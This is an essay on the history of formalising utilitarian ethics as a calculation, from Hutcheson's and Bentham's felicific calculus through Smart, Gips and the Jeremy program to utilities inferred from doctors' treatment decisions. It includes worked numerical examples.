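# Happiness as a computable quantity: attempts since the 1960s to formalise utilitarian ethics

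## What it takes to turn happiness into a number

Utilitarianism is the ethical theory that an act is better the more well-being it brings about, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Its classical version adds hedonism, the view that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Together they suggest a calculation: estimate the pleasure and pain that each available act would cause, add them up across everyone affected, and choose the act with the best balance. People wanted to calculate happiness long before computers existed, but since the 1960s statisticians, philosophers, computer scientists and cyberneticians (students of control and feedback in machines and living things) have tried to state the calculation exactly enough for a machine to carry it out.

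### Hutcheson, Bentham and Edgeworth

In 1725 the Scots-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson published an inquiry into beauty and virtue. Its long title, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* reproduces, included "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". His basic formula was M = B × A, where M is the "moment", or amount, of public good that a person produces, B is the person's benevolence and A is their ability. Rearranged, this gives B = M/A, so if two people do the same good, the one with less ability is the more virtuous. If the person stood to gain from the act, Hutcheson subtracted that interest, I, before dividing, which gives (M − I)/A. If the act went against the person's interest, he added it, which gives (M + I)/A. He concluded that an honest trader can equal a prince in virtue, because virtue depends on the good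 a person does relative to their ability.

Hutcheson also wrote that the best action is the one that "procures the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers", a phrase that later utilitarians adopted. But his algebra solved for the goodness of a motive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*, he placed value in the benevolent motive, whereas utilitarians place it in the resulting happiness. He gave no units for his variables, and when he revised the book he dropped the algebra and kept the propositions in words.

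In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham proposed a way to compute happiness itself, which later writers named the felicific calculus. In his scheme, the value of a single pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, one also needs the "fecundity" of the pleasure (the chance that more pleasures follow it), its "purity" (the chance that pains do not) and its extent (the number of people affected). One starts with a single person, values the pleasures and pains that the act causes at first, then those that come later, and strikes a balance. One repeats this for each person affected, adds up the good balances and the bad ones separately, and compares the totals. Bentham thought that people could keep this procedure in view and that their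 reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the full procedure, but he did not expect anyone to complete it before every moral judgment or every vote on a law.

For most of these circumstances Bentham had something like a unit. The economist Tom Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, traces the method to a work of 1822, in which Bentham multiplied the duration of a pleasure by its probability and discounted the result for delay at the going rate of interest. The result is roughly a number of hours. Intensity, or how good the pleasure feels, had no unit, and Bentham called it "not susceptible of precise expression". Warke concludes that Bentham never thought of happiness as a simple sum. On this reading, happiness is a list of separate pleasures and pains to which each person attaches their own imprecise weights, so some pairs of acts have no definite ranking.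 Bentham's instruction to "sum up all the values" seems slightly at odds with this, but the two are compatible if each person applies the weights before adding.

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth thought that experimental psychology could supply it. Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt had been measuring sensations by counting the smallest differences that a person could notice. Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), an article that he reprinted with slight changes in his book *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), proposed to count pleasure the same way and to treat every just perceivable increment as equal, whatever the pleasure and whoever feels it. Happiness then becomes a triple integral,

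∫∫∫ dp dt dn,

in which p is the degree of pleasure, t is time and n is the number of people. His problem was to find the distribution of wealth and labour, and the size and quality of the population, that make this integral as large as possible.

Edgeworth's rule for distributing wealth works almost like a program. It hands out wealth in small portions, giving each to the person who would get the most extra pleasure from it. He assumed that extra wealth brings less extra pleasure as a person grows richer, so people with an equal capacity for pleasure end up with equal shares, and people with a greater capacity get more. The reasoning is sound, but applying it requires knowing who has the greater capacity. There was not yet a science of measuring pleasure, so Edgeworth relied on what he admitted were "supposed" differences, ranking the civilised above the savage, the well-born and talented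 above the labourer, and men above women. His calculus therefore endorsed much of the social order of Victorian England, though he claimed for it only "a general bias" and no definite direction.

### What a programmer has to write down

A programmer has to specify every step of the process that Bentham could simply advise a legislator to keep in view. Suppose a town wants a program to choose between two bus timetables by the happiness they produce. The programmer needs a list of the people who count and a number for how each of them fares under each timetable. The numbers need units, so that a 3 for one passenger means the same as a 3 for another, or at least has a known relation to it. The program also needs what philosophers and economists call an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many people's welfare numbers into one number or one ranking. Finally, it needs an objective function,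 the quantity it is meant to maximise.

A hedonist usually starts with momentary happiness, u(t), a number for how good or bad a person feels at time t, with zero as neutral. Lifetime welfare, which is how well the whole life goes for the person who lives it, is then the sum or integral of u(t) from birth to death. In practice, a programmer doesn't have u(t) and must use a measurable proxy, such as a satisfaction rating or a smile captured on camera.

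Writing a program to calculate happiness settles questions that a philosopher can leave open, whether or not anyone thinks about them. If the inputs for a transport route omit the people who live along it, their sleep gets a weight of zero. The same happens when no common unit of happiness is specified. A programmer who treats two passengers' ratings as interchangeable because both run from 0 to 10 has decided how their feelings compare.

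### Why order is not enough

Which arithmetic makes sense for a set of numbers depends on how much information they carry. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the second runner beat the third, but not by how much. Any change to the numbers that preserves their order loses no information. An interval scale also gives the relative size of differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. The only changes that lose no information are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to every number. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and weight do, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as heavy as another.

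If policy X gives two people happiness levels of 3 and 3, and policy Y gives them 1 and 6, Y has the larger sum. Taking the square root of each number keeps the levels in the same order but gives X the larger sum, about 3.46 to Y's 3.45.

| | First person | Second person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Policy Y | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Policy X, square roots | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Policy Y, square roots | 1 | 2.45 | 3.45 |

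X now comes out slightly ahead. If the original numbers recorded only order, the square roots record it equally well, so there is no fact about which policy has the greater total. On an interval scale, however, Y stays ahead under any permitted change. Doubling every number and adding 5, for example, gives totals of 22 for X and 24 for Y.

But Y wins only as long as both people's numbers change together. If we halve only the second person's numbers, X beats Y by 4.5 to 4. A separate interval scale for each person is therefore not enough either. Ranking X and Y also requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain in welfare is larger or smaller than another's.

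Warke gives an example that shows how easily such a judgement can enter the calculation unnoticed. Two friends, Ben and Geri, can visit an exhibition of photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe or one by Ansel Adams. Ben, who finds some of Mapplethorpe's work impious, gets 6.8 units of net pleasure from Mapplethorpe and 9 from Adams. Geri gets 7.2 and 6. Adams has the higher total, 15 to 14. To follow Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one, Warke scaled each person's weights for the various pleasures and pains to add up to 1. Ben's are 0.3 for the pictures, 1.2 for the company and −0.5 for the impiety, which add up to 1 only because the last is negative. If the weights are instead added without their signs, Ben's total is 2 and Geri's is 1, so equalising them means halving Ben's figures. Mapplethorpe then has the higher total, 10.6 to 10.5. Both rules treat the friends equally in some sense,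 and the friends' feelings give no grounds for choosing between the rules.

In all these cases the same people exist whichever option is chosen, so the position of zero on the happiness scale doesn't affect the comparison. It starts to matter when an option changes how long people live or how many people there are, and total and average happiness can then also rank the options differently.

### Two meanings of "utility"

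"Utility", the word for the numbers in most of this literature, has two meanings, and confusing them has done real harm. It can mean an amount of felt happiness or a number that represents what a person prefers.

In *'Utility'*, the philosopher John Broome (1999) traces how the word's meaning changed. Bentham used it for the tendency of an object to produce pleasure or happiness. W. S. Jevons brought it into economics in the 1870s, and later economists gradually came to use it for the result rather than the tendency, so that a person's utility meant the person's own good. In the twentieth century economists found that they did not need to refer to the feeling at all. To explain what a shopper buys, they needed to know only which baskets of goods she prefers to which others, and they could represent those preferences with any set of numbers that gives preferred baskets higher values. Utility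 in this second sense is whatever such numbers measure. A father who chooses to sit up all night with a sick child by definition gets more utility from sitting up than from sleeping, however wretched the night. Since the numbers record only order, the square-root example applies fully to them, and they cannot be added up.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more than a ranking from a person's preferences by looking at choices between gambles. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey had done this earlier, but few noticed.) They assumed that a person can rank any two gambles, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also assumed that no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, would decide the choice. Finally, mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third outcome must not reverse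 the person's preference between them. Given these axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility. Suppose the best outcome is a month in Italy, with a utility of 1, and the worst is a month at work, with a utility of 0. To find the utility of a month at home, we offer the person a choice between home for certain and a lottery with probability p of Italy and 1 − p of work, and vary p until they have no preference. If that happens at p = 0.7, home has a utility of 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences in utility do not depend on them, so this is an interval scale.

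The economist Kenneth Arrow warned in 1951 against concluding from the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers that happiness is measurable after all, in a passage that Broome quotes at length in *Lessons from economics*. Arrow observed that one could just as well square the numbers and describe the person as maximising the expected value of the square root, since the choices would be the same. Suppose that three outcomes would give someone felt happiness of 0, 4 and 16, and that she dislikes gambling with her happiness so much that she is indifferent between the 4 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 16. The lottery method puts the middle outcome halfway up the scale, although in felt happiness it is a quarter of the way up, because her utilities mix how good things are for her with how she feels about risk.

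John Harsanyi, another economist, disagreed. He argued in 1975 that these utilities express the importance people attach to their needs and interests, and so belong in ethics. Broome thinks this argument relies on little more than the word "utility", though he grants that Harsanyi's work contains a better one. The construction alone doesn't settle whether the utilities matter ethically. It also doesn't solve the problem of comparing them between people, since everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1 only by stipulation.

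### Five positions

People who have tried to formalise utilitarian ethics, or have argued against trying, fall roughly into five camps. Hedonists add up felt pleasure and take the total literally. Decision theorists infer utilities from choices, by working out what values a person must assign to outcomes if their choices maximise expected utility. Many machine-learning researchers would rather have a machine learn ethics from examples of human judgement than write the formula themselves. Others formalise ethics with logic or mathematics but don't combine everything into a single total. Some reject the calculation because they think putting ethics into this form is itself a mistake.

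## Adding up pleasure: the hedonists' formulas and programs

Hedonists who want to calculate treat pleasure as a real quantity. They think a person has some amount of it at any given moment, whether or not anyone can measure it, and that ethics consists of finding these amounts and adding them up. Edgeworth had hoped that psychologists would supply the measurements. They had not done so by the early 1960s, but James Olds and Peter Milner had found regions of the rat brain where an electric current seemed to produce pleasure. If a switch could turn pleasure on, people might one day produce it in bulk, which raised the question of what someone who believed in adding up pleasure would then have to do.

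### Billions of happy rats

The British statistician I. J. Good published "A Problem for the Hedonist" (1962), a piece of little more than a page with no symbols or formulas, in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what he called partly-baked ideas. Good asks the reader to suppose that pleasure always goes with a particular kind of pattern in an electromagnetic field or some other physical system, and that people can make such patterns in the laboratory. An altruistic hedonist, who wants as much pleasure as possible whoever has it, then has to decide whether to spend a large part of the world's resources on intense pleasure-fields. Good notes that Edgeworth had vaguely hinted at this possibility in 1881.

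Since many readers would find inanimate pleasure far-fetched, he gave a second version, in which he asked whether we should breed billions of rats and give each one a machine that stimulates the pleasure centres of its brain. The machines could switch themselves off at mealtimes so that the rats did not starve. He answered the objection that pleasure is not happiness by saying that the rats would presumably be happy. He thought the scheme absurd, for rats or for people, and took its absurdity as a common-sense refutation of altruistic hedonism. He suggested instead, with a question mark, that we should maximise the chance of the human race being immortal.

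Good argues against the hedonist while accepting almost all of the hedonist's assumptions, including that pleasure comes in amounts and that a rat's pleasure could be compared with a person's. He objects to the conclusion that follows from adding up pleasure once it is easy to produce. A hedonist can reply that the rats would take more resources than they are worth, but that is an empirical matter and might change. The hedonist can also accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. But the hedonist can't exclude the rats because they are rats, since a sum of pleasure has no term for the kind of creature that feels it.

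The next entry in the same anthology, by the writer Stefan Themerson, does use symbols. He imagined a hunter whose need for food releases a hormone, n, and whose frightened prey gives off an odourless substance, d, that drives other animals away. The hunter spares the prey when d is greater than n and kills it when n is greater. Because he cannot smell d, he doesn't know why he held back, and he invents a being who forbids him to kill except when he needs food. Themerson wondered whether finding such a substance would bring ethics within reach of physics. But his n and d are opposing strengths inside one animal, and he never adds them across animals. They would explain why the hunter refrains but wouldn't measure how much good he does by refraining.

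### Smart's electrode operator

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart published a defence of utilitarianism in 1961 and revised it as his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), written with Williams. He defended act-utilitarianism, the view that an action's rightness depends only on how good or bad its consequences are. He did not think he could prove this view, since he held that ultimate moral principles express attitudes. He appealed instead to an attitude he expected his readers to share, a benevolence in which one counts oneself as neither more nor less than anybody else. His main objection to moral rules that ignore consequences was that following them will sometimes cause avoidable misery, and that anyone who follows them even then is open to the charge of heartlessness.

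Smart stated the theory in hedonistic form for simplicity, but he declined to take sides between Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who ranked some pleasures above others in quality. He illustrated the difference with algebra, using x for how pleasant an experience is, and y and z for its other good qualities. For Mill, the value of the experience behaves like x × y × z, so an experience with no pleasure in it has no value. For G. E. Moore, who thought that states of mind such as acquiring knowledge have value apart from their pleasantness, it behaves more like (x + 1) × y × z, which need not be zero when x is. Smart called this a very rough analogy. By the same analogy, Bentham's formula would be x alone, which makes it by far the easiest of the three to program, because it doesn't require defining y and z.

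Smart used Olds and Milner's experiments to examine what x alone commits one to. Their rats learned to press a lever that sent current into their own brains, ignored food to get at it, and in some cases pressed it every few seconds for hours. Smart pictured a bald man of the future with several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating and one for drinking. Hedonists usually object to crude pleasures because they lead to few further pleasures and often to a headache. Smart removed this objection by stipulating that the man does a full day's work before spending a few hours at the switch, and suffers no after-effects. He also supposed that medicine and agriculture had advanced so far that most of humanity could spend most of its time the same way. He concluded that a pure hedonist would have to accept this as the society that ethics has been aiming for. The philosopher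 Robert Nozick's better-known experience machine, of 1974, is a similar thought experiment.

Smart himself hesitated, and he traced his hesitation to the word "happy". The operator is certainly contented and enjoying himself. But most of us would be dismayed to hear that we were going to become electrode operators tomorrow, even if we knew we would then be perfectly satisfied. On Smart's account, calling someone happy partly describes the person and partly expresses the speaker's own favourable attitude to being in that state. If so, hedonists have to measure enjoyment rather than happiness. An instrument might in principle register how much the operator enjoys himself, but no reading of his brain could include other people's approval of the way he lives.

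Smart was readier than most to follow the formula elsewhere. He imagined a universe containing a single conscious being, who falsely believes that others are in torment and delights in it. Smart preferred that universe to an empty one, and also to one whose only inhabitant grieves over the imagined torments, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. He thought we feel revulsion because real sadists nearly always do harm. He was less sure about farm animals. If a contented sheep is strictly as good as a contented philosopher, we ought to aim for fewer people and many more sheep, which he found hard to accept.

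Smart thought none of this mattered much for the decisions people actually faced. Poetry and mathematics lead to further pleasures and useful discoveries, so a hedonistic schoolmaster would encourage them for the same reasons as anyone else. But this defence depends on the facts, and Smart admitted that it might fail "in a world made safe for electrode operators".

### From comparing situations to calculating

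Smart at first tried to do without a sum. He said a benevolent person need only imagine the whole future that would follow from each act and say which future they prefer. This requires only an ordinal judgement, and it leaves room for people to disagree. For example, four equally able brothers could all go to a middling private school, or one could go to Eton while the other three go to an uninspiring grammar school. Two sympathetic parents might choose differently without disagreeing about any fact, whereas a program that added up the boys' happiness would settle the choice by comparing the totals.

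What pushed Smart back towards a calculus was uncertainty. Nobody can list the complete futures that might follow from an act and give each a probability, because each future is made up of many separate effects, some likely and some not. He showed how one could proceed if the separate effects had numerical probabilities. Suppose that act X gives Smith a 4/5 chance of enjoying an ice-cream and a 1/5 chance of toothache, and gives Jones a 3/5 chance of the pleasure of sympathy and a 2/5 chance of the displeasure of envy. Act Y does nothing to Smith and gives Jones a 3/5 chance of falling asleep and a 2/5 chance of going for a walk. We then replace each chance with a crowd:

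- **for X:** four people like Smith eating ice-cream, one with toothache, three people like Jones feeling sympathy and two feeling envy;
- **for Y:** three people like Jones asleep and two out walking.

The benevolent person compares the two crowds and picks one. The method is ingenious because it turns a question about risk into one about numbers of people, which is easier to imagine. But it assumes that a one-in-five risk of toothache for Smith is exactly as bad as a certain toothache for one of five Smiths. Expected-value arithmetic makes the same assumption, so Smart was still using the calculus, but with imaginary people. Anyone who thinks that a certain victim matters more than a small risk spread over several people will reject this equivalence.

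Smart also held that an agent should maximise expected benefit rather than choose the act that will probably turn out best. Suppose one act is certain to produce 1 unit of pleasure, and another has a 40 per cent chance of producing 3 units and otherwise produces none. The first will turn out better six times in ten, but the second has the larger expected benefit, 1.2 units. Smart kept the word "right" for the act that in fact has the best results, and called the act with the best expected results "rational", which is the most a program can be designed to find.

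Smart defended adding up pleasure and pain across people with an argument that he admitted was rhetorical. If it is rational for me to accept the pain of the dentist's chair to spare myself a toothache, he asked, why is it not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones when nothing else will spare Robinson an equal toothache? Anyone who thinks about fairness will notice that Jones, unlike me, gets nothing for his pain. Smart replied that war, mining and the fight against disease constantly force us to make some people suffer for the general good, but he conceded that a restrained theory built on fairness could survive his argument.

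Smart worried most about the probabilities. Frank Ramsey, and later Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, had shown how to assign numbers to a person's degrees of belief, but those beliefs can be consistent and still badly biased. Smart wanted objective probabilities for events such as the outbreak of a war, and he did not know how to get them. He wrote that until someone found a way, utilitarianism had no secure theoretical basis, though neither did ordinary prudence. He gave the missing unit of pleasure far less attention. He mentioned Robert McNaughton's 1953–54 article "A metrical concept of happiness" only to say that it neglects probability and so cannot yield a complete calculus.

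### Gips's weighted sum

A program has no benevolent feelings to consult, so it can't imagine two futures and prefer one. James Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, listed what it would need instead. A robot that judged acts by their consequences would have to describe the present situation, generate possible actions, predict the situation that each would lead to, and evaluate those situations. Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, did not play down the difficulty of prediction, but he located the ethics in the last step, the evaluation function. Schemes for evaluating a situation by its consequences generally have the form

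∑ wᵢ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or goodness that falls to person i, and wᵢ is the weight that the scheme gives to that person.

The weights can express different moralities. An ethical egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0, which Gips noted simplifies the calculation. An altruist gives himself 0 and everybody else a positive weight. A utilitarian weights everyone equally. Someone who worries that utilitarianism is unjust can give more weight to people who are worse off. Gips suspected that most people give more weight to those they know, and asked whether the reader would sacrifice a close relative so that two strangers in a distant country could live.

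The formula does not specify who counts as a person. Gips listed groups whose status people have disputed, including women, strangers, people of other races, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. Good had already suggested, in another essay in his anthology, that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all, and if they do, a hedonist has no reason to leave them out.

Gips, who was not himself a hedonist, thought that systems of moral rules offered more hope for building an ethical robot than theories that look to consequences. The latter might seem the most scientific and the easiest to build into a robot, he wrote, but they face a "tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict people's pleasure in a form that one can add, or even compare. He did see one advantage in a utilitarian robot, which is that it could live by a theory that critics say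 is too demanding for any human being. A person who tried to do the most good at every moment could hardly buy dinner in a restaurant without wondering whether the money should have gone to starving children. A government or a rich philanthropist might build thousands of these robots and send them out to help people, although Gips wondered whether we would like the results.

### Jeremy

In the early 2000s the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote such a program and named it Jeremy, after Bentham. Their project's website, Machine Ethics, dates it to a workshop in 2004. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because, they explained in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), it is the one ethical theory that is clearly an attempt to make ethics computable.

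On Jeremy's input screen, the user describes an action, names a person it affects, and gives two rough estimates. The first is how pleasant or unpleasant the action will be for that person, on five levels from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", which the program converts to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The second is whether that effect is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The user does this for every person affected and every action under consideration. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the largest total. If two actions tie, it displays both, which are equally right under the theory.

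Jeremy simplifies the full calculation. The same researchers' general algorithm for hedonistic act utilitarianism has a third factor, the duration of the pleasure or displeasure:

total net pleasure = ∑ (intensity × duration × probability),

with one term for each person affected. Duration multiplied by intensity is a crude version of the integral of u(t), in which the feeling stays at one level and then stops. Bentham's nearness in time has dropped out, and so have fecundity and purity, unless the user allows for them when estimating the other numbers.

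Suppose Rosa and Sam share a flat and are deciding whether to hold a party on Saturday night or cook dinner for themselves. Rosa would love the party, and Sam might quite like it. Mr Idris, who lives downstairs, would have a dreadful night if he were at home, but he usually spends weekends with his daughter.

| | Party | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Sam | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
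| Mr Idris | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Jeremy recommends the party. Sam then remembers that the daughter is away this month, and changes only the likelihood of Mr Idris's bad night, from "not very likely" to "somewhat likely". Mr Idris's term goes from −0.4 to −1.0, the party's total drops to 1.1, and Jeremy recommends dinner instead.

The party and dinner tie when the probability of the bad night is exactly 0.25, and Jeremy's only setting near that figure is 0.2. If Sam believes the probability is 0.3, the nearest option is "not very likely" and the program chooses the party, although using 0.3 would give the party 1.5 and favour dinner. Duration can also reverse the result. If the evening's pleasure lasts four hours for Rosa and Sam whichever they choose, while a ruined night and the morning after last eight hours for Mr Idris, the first set of probabilities gives the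 party 5.2 and dinner 6.4.

Because the scale's worst score is −2, a user can enter both a sleepless night and an agonising injury as "very displeasurable". Three people who are very likely to be somewhat pleased (2.4 between them) outweigh one who is very likely to suffer as badly as the scale allows (−1.6). A longer scale would help, but somebody would then have to decide how many mild pleasures an agony is worth. Each person also gets only one level of pleasure and one likelihood for each act, so Smart's Smith, who may get an ice-cream or a toothache, does not fit into a single entry unless the user first works out an average for him. Any leftover probability counts as zero, so zero has to mean "no effect". If the five levels ran from 5 down to 1 instead, with 3 as neutral, the first version of Rosa and Sam's problem would come out in favour of dinner.

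### What the machine does better, and what it is given

Anderson and colleagues set four tests for a theory meant to guide an agent's actions. It should never imply that an action is both right and wrong in the same circumstances, it should have an answer for every dilemma, people should be able to follow it, and its answers should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They judged that hedonistic act utilitarianism passes the first two tests and can be made practical. They also thought that an ideal version of Jeremy might follow the theory better than a person does, because a machine does the arithmetic strictly instead of guessing at totals, need not favour itself or its friends as people do, and, if it is more thorough, would consider options that people overlook.

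These advantages are real, and consistency and completeness are perhaps the most secure of them. A morality with several rules can require someone both to keep a promise and to break it. Ranking acts by a single total avoids this, because any two totals can be compared, so every finite list of acts has a winner or a tie. But both guarantees apply only once the numbers have been entered. Rosa and Sam could enter different estimates of the same evening into the same program and get opposite verdicts, each of them consistent. Jeremy also ranks only the acts that its user types in, so if neither Rosa nor Sam thinks of inviting Mr Idris to the party, the program won't suggest it.

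Impartiality is a harder case. Jeremy has no box for weights and gives each person on the screen a weight of 1, so Rosa cannot openly count her own pleasure double, as she could with Gips's formula. Using that formula on the first set of figures, a purely egoistic Rosa would choose the party by 1.6 to 0.8, while a purely altruistic Rosa, who counted only Sam and Mr Idris, would choose dinner by 0.8 to 0.1. Jeremy removes that choice of weights, as a utilitarian would want. But Rosa can still describe her own fun as "very pleasurable" and Mr Idris's bad night as merely "somewhat displeasurable", or forget that he exists. Smart described this kind of bias in a man who has informally promised to take one job and is then offered a better-paid one. The man may well underestimate the harm of breaking his word and overestimate the good he could do with the money. Jeremy would correct his addition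 but not these estimates. Smart thought the man would often do better to trust the ordinary rule about promises than his own calculation.

The argument that has lasted best is that trying to write the program shows people what they have left vague, regardless of the program's verdicts. Gips complained that philosophers had written shelves of books about ethical systems that turn out not to be nearly detailed enough to implement. He quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that a person doesn't really understand something until he can teach it to a computer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same point in a 2006 talk when he said that "AI makes Philosophy honest", as quoted in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*.

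Jeremy partly bears this out. A reader of Bentham can agree that likelihood matters without deciding whether "not very likely" means one chance in five or one in three, but what Rosa and Sam should do with their evening depends on the answer. The program's author has to choose a figure, which others can then see and dispute, but the program doesn't help with the choice. The figure of 0.2 is a guess at what people mean by "not very likely", and so is the assumption that a very pleasant evening is exactly twice as good as a somewhat pleasant one, so both could be wrong even though the program states them explicitly.

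Anderson and colleagues judge that most ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism fails the fourth test, agreement with intuition. One could construct a case in which killing one unimportant person to save five important ones would give the higher total. The three researchers accepted the objection and moved on to a theory with several duties. The objection is to what Jeremy maximises, so it would stand even if every estimate were perfect.

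The estimates are a separate problem. The user of Jeremy supplies the acts, the people, the pleasures and the likelihoods, and the programmer supplies the values that stand for them. The machine only multiplies, adds and compares the totals, which in Rosa and Sam's case would take a few seconds on paper. This may be acceptable in an advisory program, which has a user at the keyboard, but a household robot has nobody to enter the estimates each time it acts. Christopher Cloos's *The Utilibot Project* proposed an autonomous home robot that would choose its actions by decision theory and a utilitarian standard. It would have to work out for itself how much each person in the house stood to enjoy or suffer, which Jeremy leaves to the user.

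## Inferring utilities from choices: doctors, road safety and health

A household robot such as the one Cloos proposed cannot directly observe what the people in the house feel. Doctors have much the same problem with their patients, yet they regularly decide whether the chance of a better life is worth the risk of a shorter one. From the 1960s, a number of statisticians, doctors and economists proposed inferring utilities from decisions like these. If we know what someone chose and how likely each outcome was, and we assume they were maximising expected utility, we can calculate the values they placed on the outcomes. "Utility" here means a number that represents preferences, the second of its two senses, so nobody has to measure a feeling.

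### What a doctor's decisions imply

I. J. Good helped to develop this method. In 1970 he and Wilfred Card, a professor at the University of Glasgow, published "The estimation of the implicit utilities of medical consultants". Implicit utilities are values inferred from decisions. Card and Good described cases to consultants, the senior doctors in British hospitals, asked what they would do, and separately estimated the probabilities of the outcomes. Each answer yields an inequality, because a consultant who maximises expected utility must expect at least as much utility from the treatment he picks as from the one he rejects. An algorithm then looks for utilities that fit the inequalities, tolerating some inconsistent answers.

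In the filmed lecture *The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine, Part Two*, Card (1975) explained why he started from doctors rather than patients. Only the patient experiences the illness, but he often lacks the information to estimate utilities. Card thought that a doctor would have to estimate them, allowing for the attitudes of the patient and his family. He regarded utilities as whatever underlies the consistency of doctors' actions, and thought we can find them only by observing how doctors behave in real or simulated cases.

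Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it and H the harm of treating someone who does not. If the chance of disease is p, treatment has the higher expected utility when pB > (1 − p)H, or B/H > (1 − p)/p. A doctor who treats whenever p exceeds 0.2 therefore values the benefit of treating a sick patient at 0.8/0.2 = 4 times the harm of treating a healthy one.

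Few doctors could state such a threshold, but their answers to particular cases can narrow it down.

| Chance of disease | Decision | Implied ratio, B/H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Do not treat | Less than 9 |
| 0.18 | Do not treat | Less than 4.56 |
| 0.22 | Treat | More than 3.55 |
| 0.40 | Treat | More than 1.5 |

These answers place the ratio between 3.55 and 4.56. If the same doctor then declines to treat a patient whose chance is 0.3, the ratio must also be less than 2.33, and no number satisfies all five conditions. A program could look for a ratio that contradicts as few answers as possible, but a ratio of 4 contradicts only the answer at 0.3, and a ratio of 2 contradicts only the one at 0.22. The program therefore needs more cases or a rule for deciding which answer was the mistake.

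Doctors can also use the relation in reverse, starting from the benefit and harm of treatment to calculate the chance of disease at which to begin it. In *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie credit Pauker and Kassirer with this threshold method and regard it as an elegant answer to the complaint that full decision analysis takes too long for ordinary practice.

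The inference depends on assumptions about the doctor's beliefs and motives. If she believes that patients with a stated chance of 0.2 actually have a chance of 0.4, the same threshold implies a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4. If she treats readily because she fears being sued, the calculation will count her fear as a benefit to the patient. Consistent choices do not rule out these errors. As the decision theorist Peter Wakker points out, the axioms of expected utility frame a risky medical decision in terms of probabilities and utilities but do not fix their values. A doctor who cared mainly about avoiding lawsuits could satisfy every axiom.

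*Utility Estimation of a Set of States of Health*, which Card and Rusinkiewicz presented in a shorter version in 1976, tested how consistent people are when outcomes differ in just one respect. They imagined a patient who had lost the sight of one eye, and chose eight levels of vision for the other, from no perception of light to perfect sight. They gave each of eight decision makers 24 wagers. In each wager, the patient had an intermediate level of sight, and an operation would either improve it or make it worse. The decision maker had to name the lowest odds of success at which he would advise the operation.

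For all eight, utility rose in a straight line with the logarithm of visual acuity, so doubling the patient's acuity was worth the same wherever he started. This has a curious consequence. If success has probability p and failure q, the decision maker is indifferent when

p/q = (utility now − utility after failure) / (utility after success − utility now).

The slope of his line multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction, so it cancels out. Everyone should therefore accept the same odds, however much they value their sight. For a patient with a fifth of normal acuity, an operation that might double or halve it is worth having whenever success is more likely than failure. A surgeon can use this result without knowing how much the patient values his sight. But a hospital choosing which of two patients to operate on would want to know that, and it cannot learn it from these wagers.

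### Putting a price on risk

Card thought that a health service with limited money would also need to compare health with cost. In one hospital unit, home dialysis cost over £5,000 to set up and £4,500 a year to run, and he put the highest present cost per patient at over £50,000. A service that pays this is acting as if a patient's extra years are worth at least that much, and Card wanted to compare the figure with what it spent to save other lives. In *What is the monetary value of a human life?*, Card and Mooney (1977) discussed three possible sources for a price: a person's productive capacity, the values implied by the National Health Service's decisions, and individuals' own values. They argued that each approach rests on non-monetary values, and that the choice among those values determines the method.

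*Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* argues that if public decisions reflected a consistent set of values, those values would have some claim to political legitimacy. But the values a decision implies can be quite vague. Parman (2017), in *Regulation of Markets*, describes a 1963 dissertation by Jack Carlson, who studied the US Air Force's spending on an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber. The capsule would cost $80 million to design and save between one and three lives a year. Carlson inferred that the minimum value the Air Force placed on a pilot's life was between $1.17 million and $9 million.

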